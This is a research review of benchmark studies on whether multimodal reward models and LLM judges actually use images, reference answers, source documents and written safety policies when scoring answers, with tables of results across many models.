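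A third method worked much better. It changed one fact in a correct caption, such as a fence's color from red to blue, and kept the author and style the same. The smallest model, a Qwen3-VL with 2 billion parameters, scored 76.2% on the hallucination part of VL-RewardBench after this training, up from 59.8% before. POVID also used inserted errors, so the difference in results may come from how much else the edit changes. Meta's developers similarly altered numbers and other visual details in rejected answers to make their reward model rely on the image (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

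Small edits can still leave clues that don't depend on the image, such as a colour that is implausible for the object. Length also remained a problem in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, even though two thirds of the pairs matched exactly in length and the rejected caption was only about 5% shorter in the rest. On the safety part of Multimodal RewardBench, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% and the 8-billion one 18.7%. Training had led one model to score longer answers higher and the other to score shorter ones higher, and length largely decided the result on those pairs.

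### Training on text alone

Developers might not need image preferences if reward models can do well when trained on text alone. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately on more than ten datasets, some with no images. Training on Ultra-Hard, a text-only set of 63,000 pairs, gave an average of 71.5% on multimodal reward benchmarks. The popular image datasets RLAIF-V and MMPR gave 65.1% and 64.0%, but the best image dataset gave 74.0%.

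These models were given images at test time and started from a model that could already read them, so the result doesn't mean that they scored without using them. *BaseReward* attributes much of the benefit to the safety and maths content of the text data. Recognising a dangerous reply or a faulty calculation helps with many benchmark items, whether or not they include an image.

The advantage disappears on errors about the image itself. On the hallucination part of VL-RewardBench, four models trained on text alone scored between 57.6% and 62.6%, while training on RLAIF-V gave 92.4% and training on MMPR gave 95.5%. Some of that lead may come from familiar wording, since RLAIF-V was built for this kind of pair. The figures also need some caution, because *DT2IT-MRM* argues that the final BaseReward model's scores on VL-RewardBench are inconsistent and irreproducible. In the breakdown of the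 four text-only models, every reasoning score also equals the mean of the other two scores, to within rounding, which looks like a mistake in the table.

In *MSRL*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found a similar split with a different method. Their judge, InternVL3.5-8B, writes out its reasoning before choosing an answer. They trained it first on 400,000 text preferences, then on examples in which captions replaced the images, and finally on 20,000 examples with images. *RoVRM* (2024) had already combined text preferences and captions in this way with an older model. The scores below are percentages on VL-RewardBench.

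| Training | General | Hallucination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image preferences only | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 |
| All stages except the last, with images | 70.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 |
| All stages | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 |

Without the final stage, the judge beat the one trained only on image preferences by 13.6 points on general questions but by only 0.1 points on hallucinations. Adding the final stage raised the hallucination score by 3.6 points. Most of the preference training for the model in the middle row used text, but one step of the caption stage also included images.

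Developers now mix training examples with and without images. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model that had the highest average score on six image and video benchmarks among the open models they compared. About 48% of its 436,000 training examples contained no images, and the rest included all 17,184 examples they had collected from POVID. A high average on such benchmarks is weak evidence that a model learned to check images, because text-only training can produce much of that score. Scores on hallucination items, with and without the image, would be more informative.

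## Do multimodal models prompted as judges check answers against the image?

Some prompted judges lower their scores sharply when the image no longer supports the answer, but many barely change them. Unlike the reward models in the last section, these judges have not been fitted to one preference dataset, so cues that reveal the preferred answer in such a dataset can't fully explain why the scores barely change. The judges can still favour whichever answer reads better.

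Zou and colleagues ran six models on two benchmarks of human preferences, with and without the images. The images never improved accuracy by more than about 4 percentage points. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o scored 66.5% with the images and 65.5% without them, and LLaVA-1.6-34B scored slightly higher without them.

This is partly due to the benchmark, in which people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of pairs. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59.0 points lower on the pairs where they preferred the less informative one, which works out to roughly 26%, compared with 85% on the rest. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, its accuracy would be about 56%, not far above guessing. GPT-4o also decided which answers counted as more informative, which may have inflated its own gap, but the gap was 40.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 52.9 for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B. Differences in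 length account for only some of the gap. When Zou and colleagues equalised the lengths of the answers, it fell to 44.6 points for GPT-4o, 33.7 for Gemini and 40.2 for Llama.

The images helped more on pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, so the judges made some use of them. But accuracy on human preferences only indirectly measures whether judges check answers against the image, since people may choose a short answer for its style.

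### Blacking out or replacing the image

Lee and colleagues built MM-JudgeBias, a benchmark of 1,804 samples based on 29 older benchmarks, and tested 26 models on it with nine kinds of change to the input. Five of the changes should lower the score: a black image, an empty question, both together, an unrelated question, and an unrelated image. The other four should not affect the score: a redundant caption added to the question, an irrelevant image added to a text-only task, a slight transformation of the image, and words from the question printed over the image.

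The table shows what share of the possible points each judge deducted (Bias-Deviation), so 1 is ideal. All these judges except Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-4.1 mini reasoned before scoring.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Question and image both missing | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.917 | 0.987 |
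| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.596 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.208 | 0.223 | 0.989 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 | 0.138 | 0.992 |
| Average of all results | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.547 | 0.976 |

If the image were replaced with a black one, an answer that first scored 9 out of 10 would fall to about 1.7 with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 7.5 with GPT-5.1 and 8.6 with GPT-4.1 mini. The drop for GPT-4.1 mini is so small that it could be mostly random variation.

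The final column shows that the low-scoring judges can give low marks. GPT-5.1 deducted every possible point when the answer belonged to a different question, but less than a third of the points when the image was unrelated, and only a fifth when it had neither a question nor an image. A judge can spot an answer to the wrong question by comparing two pieces of text. To notice an unrelated image, it has to compare text with a picture and decide that the mismatch matters. GPT-5.1 seems to penalize a contradiction between texts much more readily than missing evidence.

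Larger models aren't always better at checking answers against the image. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version on both image tests, and the larger version of LLaVA-Critic also did worse than the smaller one. Lee and colleagues suggest that how developers train a model affects its judging in ways that its general ability doesn't reveal. They can't identify which part of the training is responsible, because the makers of the best and worst judges publish little about it.

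### What reasoning before the verdict changes

Lee and colleagues tested four models with extended reasoning on and off. They also tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL, which comes in separate "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions. Each cell shows the result without reasoning, then with it. In the last column, 1 means the irrelevant image left the score unchanged.

| Judge | Deduction for black image | Deduction for unrelated image | Stability when a text-only task gains an image |
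|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.539 → 0.680 | 0.973 → 0.959 | 0.814 → 0.925 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.445 → 0.556 | 0.862 → 0.905 | 0.834 → 0.921 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.278 → 0.291 | 0.818 → 0.809 | 0.888 → 0.943 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.113 → 0.391 | 0.585 → 0.634 | 0.937 → 0.940 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.237 → 0.293 | 0.648 → 0.476 | 0.837 → 0.905 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.336 → 0.177 | 0.622 → 0.529 | 0.952 → 0.927 |

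Reasoning helped five of the six judges when images were missing and five when images were irrelevant. Lee and colleagues think this is because a reasoning judge goes through everything in its input. With unrelated images, two judges improved, two got clearly worse and two changed by about 0.01. Both clear losses came from Qwen3-VL, whose two versions differ in training as well as in reasoning, so reasoning may not be the cause.

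Reasoning is also far from enough to make a judge check answers against the image. At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini each deducted at most 28% of the possible points for a black image.

### Following a small change in the image

An unrelated photograph is easy to notice, so a judge that notices one may still miss a wrong number on the right chart. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) ran a harder test on nine judges. They inserted one false visual claim into a piece of reasoning about an image, then edited the image to make the claim true. A judge that checks the claim against the image should change its verdict. Their Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is the share of verdicts that changed after this edit, minus the share that changed after re-encoding the image without altering its content. A judge that ignores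 the image scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average, 0.70. GPT-4o scored 0.43 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 0.20, although Sonnet had deducted about 90% of the points for unrelated images in Lee and colleagues' test. The two experiments use different tasks and verdicts, but their results suggest that noticing an unrelated image is much easier than checking a detail in the correct one.

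Khanbayov and Kurban warn against reading a low VGS as proof that a judge ignores images, because the judge may have failed to register the edit. They therefore also measured how often each judge scored the original reasoning above the version with the false claim, using the unedited image. They call this the grounded-error detection rate (GEDR). Under their assumptions, the share of cases in which a judge reads the original detail but misses the edited one is

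missed edits = GEDR − VGS − (verdict changes after re-encoding)

Gemini 3.5 Flash had a GEDR of 0.87, 0.17 above its VGS. Missed edits accounted for 0.14 of that gap, and instability after re-encoding accounted for the rest. InternVL3 had a GEDR of 0.64 and a VGS of 0.21, and missed edits accounted for nearly all of the gap. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-Vision caught the false claim in each of 22 science questions but had a VGS of zero.

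Khanbayov and Kurban call that last result a false alarm about a judge that does read images. This interpretation depends on their assumption that the true and false claims are equally plausible as text. A judge that rejected the false claims on their wording alone would get the same two scores. Their category of missed edits also includes edits that a judge perceives but overrides with its expectations, and such a judge isn't fully using its evidence.

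### Misreading the image or trusting the answer

Park and colleagues asked judges directly about the visual details they had misjudged and found that response anchoring caused more of the errors than misreading did. It accounted for 54% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors (16.4 of 30.5 percentage points) and 60% of Flex-Judge-VL-7B's (14.1 of 23.5). Flex-Judge misread a third fewer images than Qwen did, but its anchoring rate was only a seventh lower. Reading images more accurately would therefore still leave many of these errors, at least for small models like these.

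In another experiment, Park and colleagues tested whether judges preferred a correct answer to a damaged one. The judges chose the correct answer more than 80% of the time when the damaged one contained both a false visual detail and bad reasoning. Their accuracy dropped by more than 10% when the reasoning was sound and only the visual detail was false.

The reason is that a judge can often detect bad reasoning from the text alone. Suppose one answer to the question about TikTok likes says that Charli D'Amelio has 5.2 million and another account 900 million, so Charli D'Amelio comes first. A judge can reject this without the chart, because 5.2 million is less than 900 million. If the answer instead concludes that she comes second, the logic is fine, and the judge needs the chart to find the error in the figures. In the earlier notation, bad reasoning lowers t(q, a), the part of the score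 that depends only on the text, but a false detail in a fluent answer leaves it almost unchanged, so the judge has to use *e* to tell the answers apart. A judge can therefore do well on a benchmark full of badly reasoned answers and still miss errors that can only be detected by checking the image.

### Explanations make judges more lenient

Answers in real use often come with an explanation, which gives the judge more text supporting the answer. Cai and colleagues built the JUPE benchmark to measure its effect. The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke false descriptions. GPT-5.4 mini answered 96 of them wrongly and 84 correctly, then wrote a justification of 80 to 100 words for each answer. Fourteen judges saw the image, question and answer, with or without the justification, and rated the answer on a four-step scale from "definitely incorrect"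 to "definitely correct".

The justifications cut the average rejection rate for wrong answers from 42.4% to 29.7%. Deliberately persuasive arguments had a similar effect, as did the step-by-step reasoning GPT-5.4 mini had produced while answering. Judges accepted wrong answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect" 36% to 39% of the time when the answers came with a plausible explanation.

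Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. Across 180 answers, they accepted about 12 more wrong answers and about 9 more right ones. At these rates, justifications would raise accuracy if more than about 54% of the answers were right, though the judges would still miss more errors than without them.

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers from its general willingness to accept. It assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of correctness, and that the judge accepts when the impression is above some threshold. The impressions of right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves. *Discriminability*, d', is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, and the *criterion*, c, is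 the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If R_w and R_r are the shares of wrong and right answers that the judge rejects, then

d' = z(R_w) − z(R_r)

c = ½ [ z(R_w) + z(R_r) ]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. The proportions without explanations are 0.424 and 0.233, and their z values are −0.19 and −0.73. Therefore d' = −0.19 + 0.73 = 0.54 and c = ½(−0.19 − 0.73) = −0.46. The same calculation for plain justifications gives the second row.

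| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |

The judges already leaned towards accepting answers, and the justifications made them lean much further that way. Cai and colleagues computed each judge's threshold for accepting an answer (c) and its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d'), then averaged across judges. With justifications, c fell by 0.39 and d' rose by 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change in d'.

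Both values of d' are low. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a judge with a d' of 0.54 would reach only about 61% accuracy at the best possible threshold. Stricter judging would catch more errors but also reject more right answers.

Two control conditions suggest that the judges' threshold for accepting an answer depends on whether the explanation fits the answer. Generic text that sounded like an explanation but had no specific content made the judges very slightly stricter. An explanation borrowed from a different question made them much stricter, and they rejected 54.0% of right answers. The picture and the answer were the same as before, so the judges were again comparing two texts, the explanation and the answer.

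Having judges reason before the verdict did not solve the problem. Cai and colleagues had six open judges rate wrong answers on a scale from 0 to 100. When the judges answered directly, the ratings averaged 55.5 for answers without justifications and 69.6 for answers with plain justifications. When the judges were told to think step by step first, the averages were 61.9 and 73.4. The justifications then added 11.5 points instead of 14.1, but wrong answers received higher ratings both with and without them.

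### What the image still contributes

Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment on 11 of the judges with a blank image. The last column is a simple measure of how well the judges told wrong answers from right ones.

| Explanation | Image | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Real | 42.6% | 25.9% | 16.7 points |
| None | Blank | 59.9% | 54.3% | 5.6 points |
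| Plain justification | Real | 25.7% | 12.8% | 12.9 points |
| Plain justification | Blank | 37.1% | 29.6% | 7.5 points |

The judges did use the images. Their d', a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was lower with a blank image in 40 of 44 comparisons across four explanation conditions, one of which had no explanation. Looking only at wrong answers would have given the opposite impression, because without the image the judges became more likely to reject any answer, including wrong ones.

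With a blank image, the judges rejected 54.3% of right answers when the answer stood alone but 29.6% when it came with a justification. A description of the image apparently made them less likely to reject an answer because the image was blank. This may help explain why so many judges in Lee and colleagues' test gave high scores to detailed answers about a black image.

The models behaved very differently from one another, which the averages don't show. With a justification and a blank image, Qwen3-VL-32B rejected 83.3% of wrong answers and 81.0% of right ones, so it reacted strongly to the missing evidence. InternVL3.5-8B rejected 11.5% of wrong answers and 4.8% of right ones, almost the same as when it had the justification and the real image (10.4% and 4.8%).

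### Two judges that resisted

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw a justification. Gemini's rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, while it rejected close to 10% of right answers in both cases. Generic text shifted Gemini's criterion by about the same amount as a real justification, so the justification's content seems to have had little influence.

Luna had a much weaker baseline. Without explanations, it rejected 28.1% of wrong answers and 22.6% of right ones, so it could barely tell them apart. With justifications, it rejected 38.5% of wrong answers and 16.7% of right ones. Generic text also helped it distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but Cai and colleagues do not establish why.

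These are differences of six and ten answers out of 96. Cai and colleagues also tested 12 of the judges on 120 questions about objects in everyday scenes, each with one right and one wrong answer. Justifications lowered the share of wrong answers that Luna rejected from 75.0% to 70.8%, and the share that Gemini rejected from 92.5% to 90.8%. Both drops are much smaller than the open models' average of 20.3 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage because its lowest available reasoning setting was "low", while the other Gemini models ran at "minimal" and the GPT models ran with no reasoning.

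On the same everyday scenes, the researchers drew a red box around the object that the answer named. The box made the object easier to find and check, but the average rejection rate for wrong answers fell further, from 57.5% with a justification alone to 50.3% with the box added.

### Irrelevant images that change the verdict

Judges can also react to images that they should ignore. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 200 sentences, each with a phrase that can be literal or figurative, such as "kicked the bucket". The models had to choose one of four labels for each sentence, from fully figurative to fully literal. In the Misleading-Image Stress Test (MIST), the sentence came with no image, a picture of the meaning it used, or a picture of the other meaning. The researchers told the models to ignore the picture and judge the sentence alone.

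Adding a matching picture changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding a misleading one changed 19.4%. Some of these changes could come from general sensitivity to the input, so Omar and colleagues also kept the picture and deleted the instruction to ignore it, which changed 11.6% of the labels. For every model, adding a picture changed more labels than deleting the instruction did. The matching picture, misleading picture and deleted instruction changed 10.0%, 9.1% and 7.7% of labels for GPT-5.2, compared with 42.2%, 39.6% and 29.3% for the much older Qwen2-VL-7B.

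The labels did not follow the content of the pictures. When a model gave different labels with the two pictures, its label moved towards the meaning shown only 37% of the time. Average agreement with the human majority stayed almost the same, at 54.4% without a picture, 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with a misleading one. The pictures changed which sentences the models got right but barely changed the total, so overall accuracy alone would not have shown the effect.

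In MIST, models labelled sentences rather than scoring another model's answers, and all of them ran with their reasoning modes off. Both pictures related to the phrase, so an unrelated one might have a different effect. The most similar test in MM-JudgeBias added an unrelated image to a text-only judging task. Scores moved by an average of 9.5% of the largest possible change, and Claude Opus 4.5's scores were less than half as unstable when it reasoned first.

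### Newer judges

The newest judges in these studies are Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. None of the studies tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. Google's models show signs of progress. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed edited images more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash did (a VGS of 0.70 against 0.46), and Gemini 3 Pro deducted more for black images than Gemini 2.5 Pro did (0.912 against 0.751). OpenAI's GPT-5.1, however, did worse on the black-image test than the older o3.

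## Do judges follow a reference or document that contradicts what they believe?

Grading against a written reference is easier for a judge than grading from an image, because the judge only has to compare two pieces of text. Most judges do this well when the reference agrees with what they believe, meaning the answer they give when asked the question directly. When the reference contradicts that answer, many judges stop following the reference, although GPT-5 and one other reasoning model did much better.

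### Swapping the reference answer

*Judging Against the Reference* tested 13 judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on four sets of questions. NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into a search engine, PopQA asks about people and other entities, SciQ covers school science, and FreshQA includes facts that change over time. The researchers replaced each reference answer with a wrong one. GPT-4o then wrote two candidate answers to each question, one to match each reference. In one example, the candidates complete a sentence about what Iceland is made of. The original reference is "volcanoes" and the swapped one is "glaciers", which gives four pairings:

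| Reference | Candidate answer | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes (original) | Volcanoes | Correct |
| Volcanoes (original) | Glaciers | Incorrect |
| Glaciers (swapped) | Glaciers | Correct |
| Glaciers (swapped) | Volcanoes | Incorrect |

The study measures accuracy separately for the original and the swapped references, and subtracts:

accuracy gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

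A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero. A judge that ignores the reference and relies on its own correct knowledge always accepts "volcanoes" and rejects "glaciers", so it scores 100% with the original reference and 0% with the swapped one.

Most judges did badly on SciQ when the replacement references came at random from other questions, even though the task should be easy because the matching answer nearly repeats the reference. The last two columns of this table break down the accuracy with swapped references. All figures are percentages.

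| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Rejected the true answer, which no longer matched | Accepted the false answer, which now matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 85.5 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 42.1 | 30.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 74.6 | 94.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 98.3 | 58.3 | 24.0 | 92.7 |
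| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 91.8 | 98.8 |

The breakdown shows that GPT-4o usually rejected the true answer when it didn't match the swapped reference, so it was using the reference. It also rejected most of the false answers that did match. In effect, an answer had to agree with both the reference and GPT-4o's own knowledge, so an accuracy near 50% doesn't mean it was guessing. Qwen-3-30B behaved the same way, while the thinking version of Qwen-3-4B tended to accept an answer that agreed with either one. Of the judges in the table, Llama-3.3-70B came closest to ignoring the reference.

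If a judge accepts only answers that agree with both the reference and its own beliefs, it might reject an up-to-date answer about a fact that changed after its training, even though the reference confirms the answer.

Random replacements can be absurd and exaggerate the problem. With plausible replacements, the gap on SciQ shrank to 22.0 points for GPT-4o, 13.2 for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.3 for GPT-5. On the other three question sets, Llama-3.3-70B lost at most 3.5 points and GPT-4o lost between 8.4 and 13.0.

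### When belief wins

In the control mentioned earlier, the swapped reference agreed with the judge's own belief. The researchers asked each judge the questions directly and, where its answer differed from the original reference, used that answer as the swapped reference. For example, GPT-4o gave "secularism" as the word for the separation of church and state, where the original reference was "separationism". With these references, the gap on NQ-Open fell almost to zero.

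This result also suggests that a conflict with the judge's belief isn't enough to cause a failure. On these questions, the judge's own answer contradicts the *original* reference, so a judge that always favoured its own belief would do worse with the original references than with the swapped ones. But accuracy was nearly the same with both, probably because the judges were less certain here. They had failed to give the reference answer themselves, so they may have known little about many of these subjects.

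Two other results support this explanation. The gap was much larger when the wrong answers were famous people, such as Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man, than when they were obscure people. A judge has plenty of information about Dwayne Johnson that conflicts with this reference, but may have almost none about an obscure person. On FreshQA, the gap was also larger for facts that never change than for fast-changing ones, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

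### Do stronger judges follow the reference?

*Judging Against the Reference* concludes that the problem persists as models become more capable, but its results support this only for increases in model size. On SciQ with random replacements, the gap for Qwen-2.5 grew from 42.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 49.3 at 32 billion and 57.6 at 72 billion. The gap for Llama-3.1 fell slightly, from 48.0 points at 8 billion parameters to 41.1 at 70 billion.

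The conclusion doesn't fit the reasoning models, though. The gap for Qwen-3-30B was 49.3 points in the ordinary version and 13.8 in the thinking version. GPT-5's gap was at most 2.8 points across all question sets and both types of replacement, while GPT-4.1's reached 41.1. Reasoning helped the small Qwen-3-4B much less, with its gap on SciQ falling only from 44.3 to 40.0. Having an ordinary model write out its reasoning isn't enough, since this widened GPT-4o's gap on SciQ. Training a large enough model to reason seems to help, but the ordinary and thinking versions of Qwen may differ in other ways too.

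Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) report a less encouraging result in *Task Matters*, whose current version includes GPT-5.2. They identified facts on which a model gave consistent answers, then gave it passages that agreed with those answers or contradicted them. Some contradictions were plausible and others absurd, such as a passage attributing the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party. When GPT-5.2 was told to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with its beliefs.

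GPT-5.2 also made the opposite mistake, relying on the passage when told to ignore it and answer from its own knowledge. Under that instruction, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible contradiction. Its answers depended on how believable the passage was, even when the instructions specified which source to use.

In these tests, GPT-5.2 answered questions rather than judging answers. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge on 50 examples. Its agreement with people had a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between two people. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. One question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The tested answer was also yes, but it repeated advice from an altered passage to use sandpaper and motor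 oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although its task was to check the answer against the reference.

Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be even more biased as judges, partly because GPT-5.2's accuracy fell steeply when it was supposed to ignore the passage. But it failed there by following the given text too closely, which is little evidence that it would overrule a reference. The 31-point loss is more relevant, though answering from a passage takes more interpretation than matching an answer to a short reference. When the models only had to copy a sentence from the passage, conflict with their beliefs did little harm. GPT-5's results in the swap experiment are therefore better evidence of how a strong model grades against a reference.

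Clear cases of overruling also seem uncommon with ordinary references. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, and a manual check of 30 of its verdicts found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference named an actor in the 2003 film. The answer explained that the two characters have no names, and the judge accepted that answer based on its own knowledge. With only 30 verdicts, the true error rate could be from almost zero to about 17%.

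### Checking answers against documents

A document is harder to use than a reference answer, because the judge has to find the relevant passage and work out what it supports. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, built ContextualJudgeBench to test this. It contains 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries based on documents, and the judge has to choose the better one by applying four criteria in order:

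1. If one answer declines to respond, decide whether the document contains enough information to answer.
2. If both answers respond, prefer the one that the document supports.
3. If it supports both equally, prefer the more complete one.
4. If they are equally complete, prefer the more concise one.

In one pair, the question is who has the first pick in this year's NBA draft, and the document covers the 2015 draft. Both answers correctly name the Minnesota Timberwolves. One adds that the Los Angeles Lakers have the first pick in 2018, which isn't in the document, so the other answer should win.

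Each judge sees every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and has to choose correctly both times, so guessing would score 25%. The best of the 20 models was OpenAI's o1 with 55.3%, followed by o3-mini with 52.6% and DeepSeek-R1 with 51.9%. The best model trained specifically for judging, SFRJudge-70B, scored 51.4%.

Reward models score each answer separately, so the order of the answers doesn't matter and guessing gives 50%. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) trained several reward models on 4,000 preference pairs designed to make them use documents. The best scored 75.2%, which is 15.5 points more than the best existing reward model they tested. The comparison with o1 is less clear, because its score of 55.3% counts only the pairs it judged correctly both times. It may have been right once on the other pairs, so its average accuracy on a single presentation could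 be anything from 55.3% to 77.7%.

The separate tests are more informative than the totals:

| Test | o1 | SFRJudge-70B | Gemma-2-Skywork-27B (reward model) | RAGferee-24B (reward model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Score from guessing* | *25* | *25* | *50* | *50* |
| Refusal, document has the answer | 96.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 92.4 |
| Refusal, document lacks the answer | 48.4 | 32.4 | 23.2 | 81.6 |
| Support, questions | 84.4 | 60.8 | 76.8 | 87.2 |
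| Support, summaries | 59.2 | 54.8 | 61.2 | 75.6 |
| Completeness, questions | 48.4 | 40.8 | 64.4 | 65.6 |
| Completeness, summaries | 63.7 | 53.4 | 69.7 | 65.3 |
| Conciseness, questions | 15.3 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 76.5 |
| Conciseness, summaries | 27.0 | 36.1 | 49.6 | 57.0 |

The 55.3% total understates how well o1 uses documents. Without the two conciseness tests, its average would be about 67%, and it did well at spotting unsupported answers to questions. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o read the explanations that six other judges gave for their correct choices. Accuracy fell by about 20 points when they counted only choices based on the right criterion, but most of the wrong reasons concerned completeness and conciseness. The judges generally decided the refusal and support tests for the right reason.

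The refusal tests show more directly how much the document affects a choice. Gemma-2-Skywork-27B preferred an answer to a refusal in 88.8% of pairs when the document contained the answer and in 76.8% when it didn't, a difference of 12 points. For RAGferee-24B, the figures were 92.4% and 18.4%, a difference of 74 points. These differences are rough measures because the two tests use different questions. Still, Gemma-2-Skywork-27B, the older reward model, seems to have learned to prefer answers to refusals almost regardless of the document.

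Xu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning models as judges caused that preference, and Coman and colleagues point out that the training data contained few examples of good refusals. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) found that most open-weight models and specialist reward models still scored only slightly above chance on ContextualJudgeBench, and that they often preferred an attempted answer to a refusal even when the document didn't contain enough information to answer.

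Coman and colleagues also removed the documents from another benchmark, RAG-RewardBench. Four existing reward models lost only about 3 to 4.5 points, so they had either made little use of the documents or not needed them. The RAGferee models scored 2.8 to 7.9 points higher without the documents. Coman and colleagues think many of the benchmark's documents are irrelevant or unhelpful. If so, the RAGferee models were influenced by material they should have ignored. Alternatively, their training in using documents may not transfer well to this benchmark.

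### Ten judges with the same passages

Fact-checking judges can also make the opposite error and decide that a document has too little information when it settles the question. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models the same passages for each of 293 claims. The dataset labels 215 of these claims as supported or refuted. Depending on the judge, 17 to 82 of those 215 (8% to 38%) ended up as "not enough information". Across all ten judges, there were 476 such verdicts. The judges themselves gave 391 of them, and an automatic check on their replies caused the other 85.

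The researchers didn't check whether each of these packets contained enough evidence, so some of the abstentions may be justified. They did check for the annotated evidence in a separate experiment with one judge, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. Of the 34 supported or refuted claims that ended as "not enough information", 33 had all the annotated evidence in the packet. The judge had abstained on 15 of those 33, and the automatic check had overturned its verdict on the other 18.

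Some of those 15 abstentions are defensible. In four cases, the passages showed that a claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site, and the judge objected that this didn't establish whether the event had happened. In another, the judge didn't accept that a passage defining benzodiazepines as drugs refutes the claim that a music genre has that name. Pavlíček and colleagues tentatively suggest that the judge required stronger proof than the people who labelled the data. Requiring stronger proof is different from overruling a passage because it contradicts what the judge believes.

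Other errors arose after the judge had read the evidence correctly. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge concluded in its reasoning that the passage refuted this, but entered "supported" as its verdict. In the ten-judge comparison, eight judges produced replies in which the verdict contradicted every passage they had assessed with confidence. In 19 of these 27 replies, the judge's assessment of the passages pointed to the right label.

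More evidence made the Qwen judge give definite verdicts too often. When it worked from small collections of passages, many of which contained nothing about the subject, it was right on 49 of 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information". With passages from all of Wikipedia, it was right on 14, and nearly all its errors were verdicts of supported or refuted. It may have treated related passages as proof or filled the gaps from its own knowledge. Wikipedia as a whole may also settle some claims that the annotators left open.

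### Changing the definition of unsafe

Judges that screen requests for safety receive a written policy, which works much like a reference because it determines the right verdict. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 such judges, including general models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One altered policy classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. The other classed any mention of a risky subject as unsafe, even a request for information about self-harm support.

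On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed 5% of their verdicts on average, although the new policies called for changing more than 15%. Removing the original policy barely changed their accuracy. A test using only that policy would have made the judges appear to follow it, even though they could reach the same verdicts from their training.

Two controls suggest that the judges could understand the altered policies. In one, Alloula and colleagues kept the definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed any mention of safety. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts as they had with the original labels. In the other, only ball sports counted as unsafe, and most judges classified every item correctly. The exceptions were the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, which got 15% to 45% of the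 items wrong when the prompts were harmful but unrelated to sport. As with the swapped references, the judges had most trouble when an instruction conflicted with something they had learned firmly.

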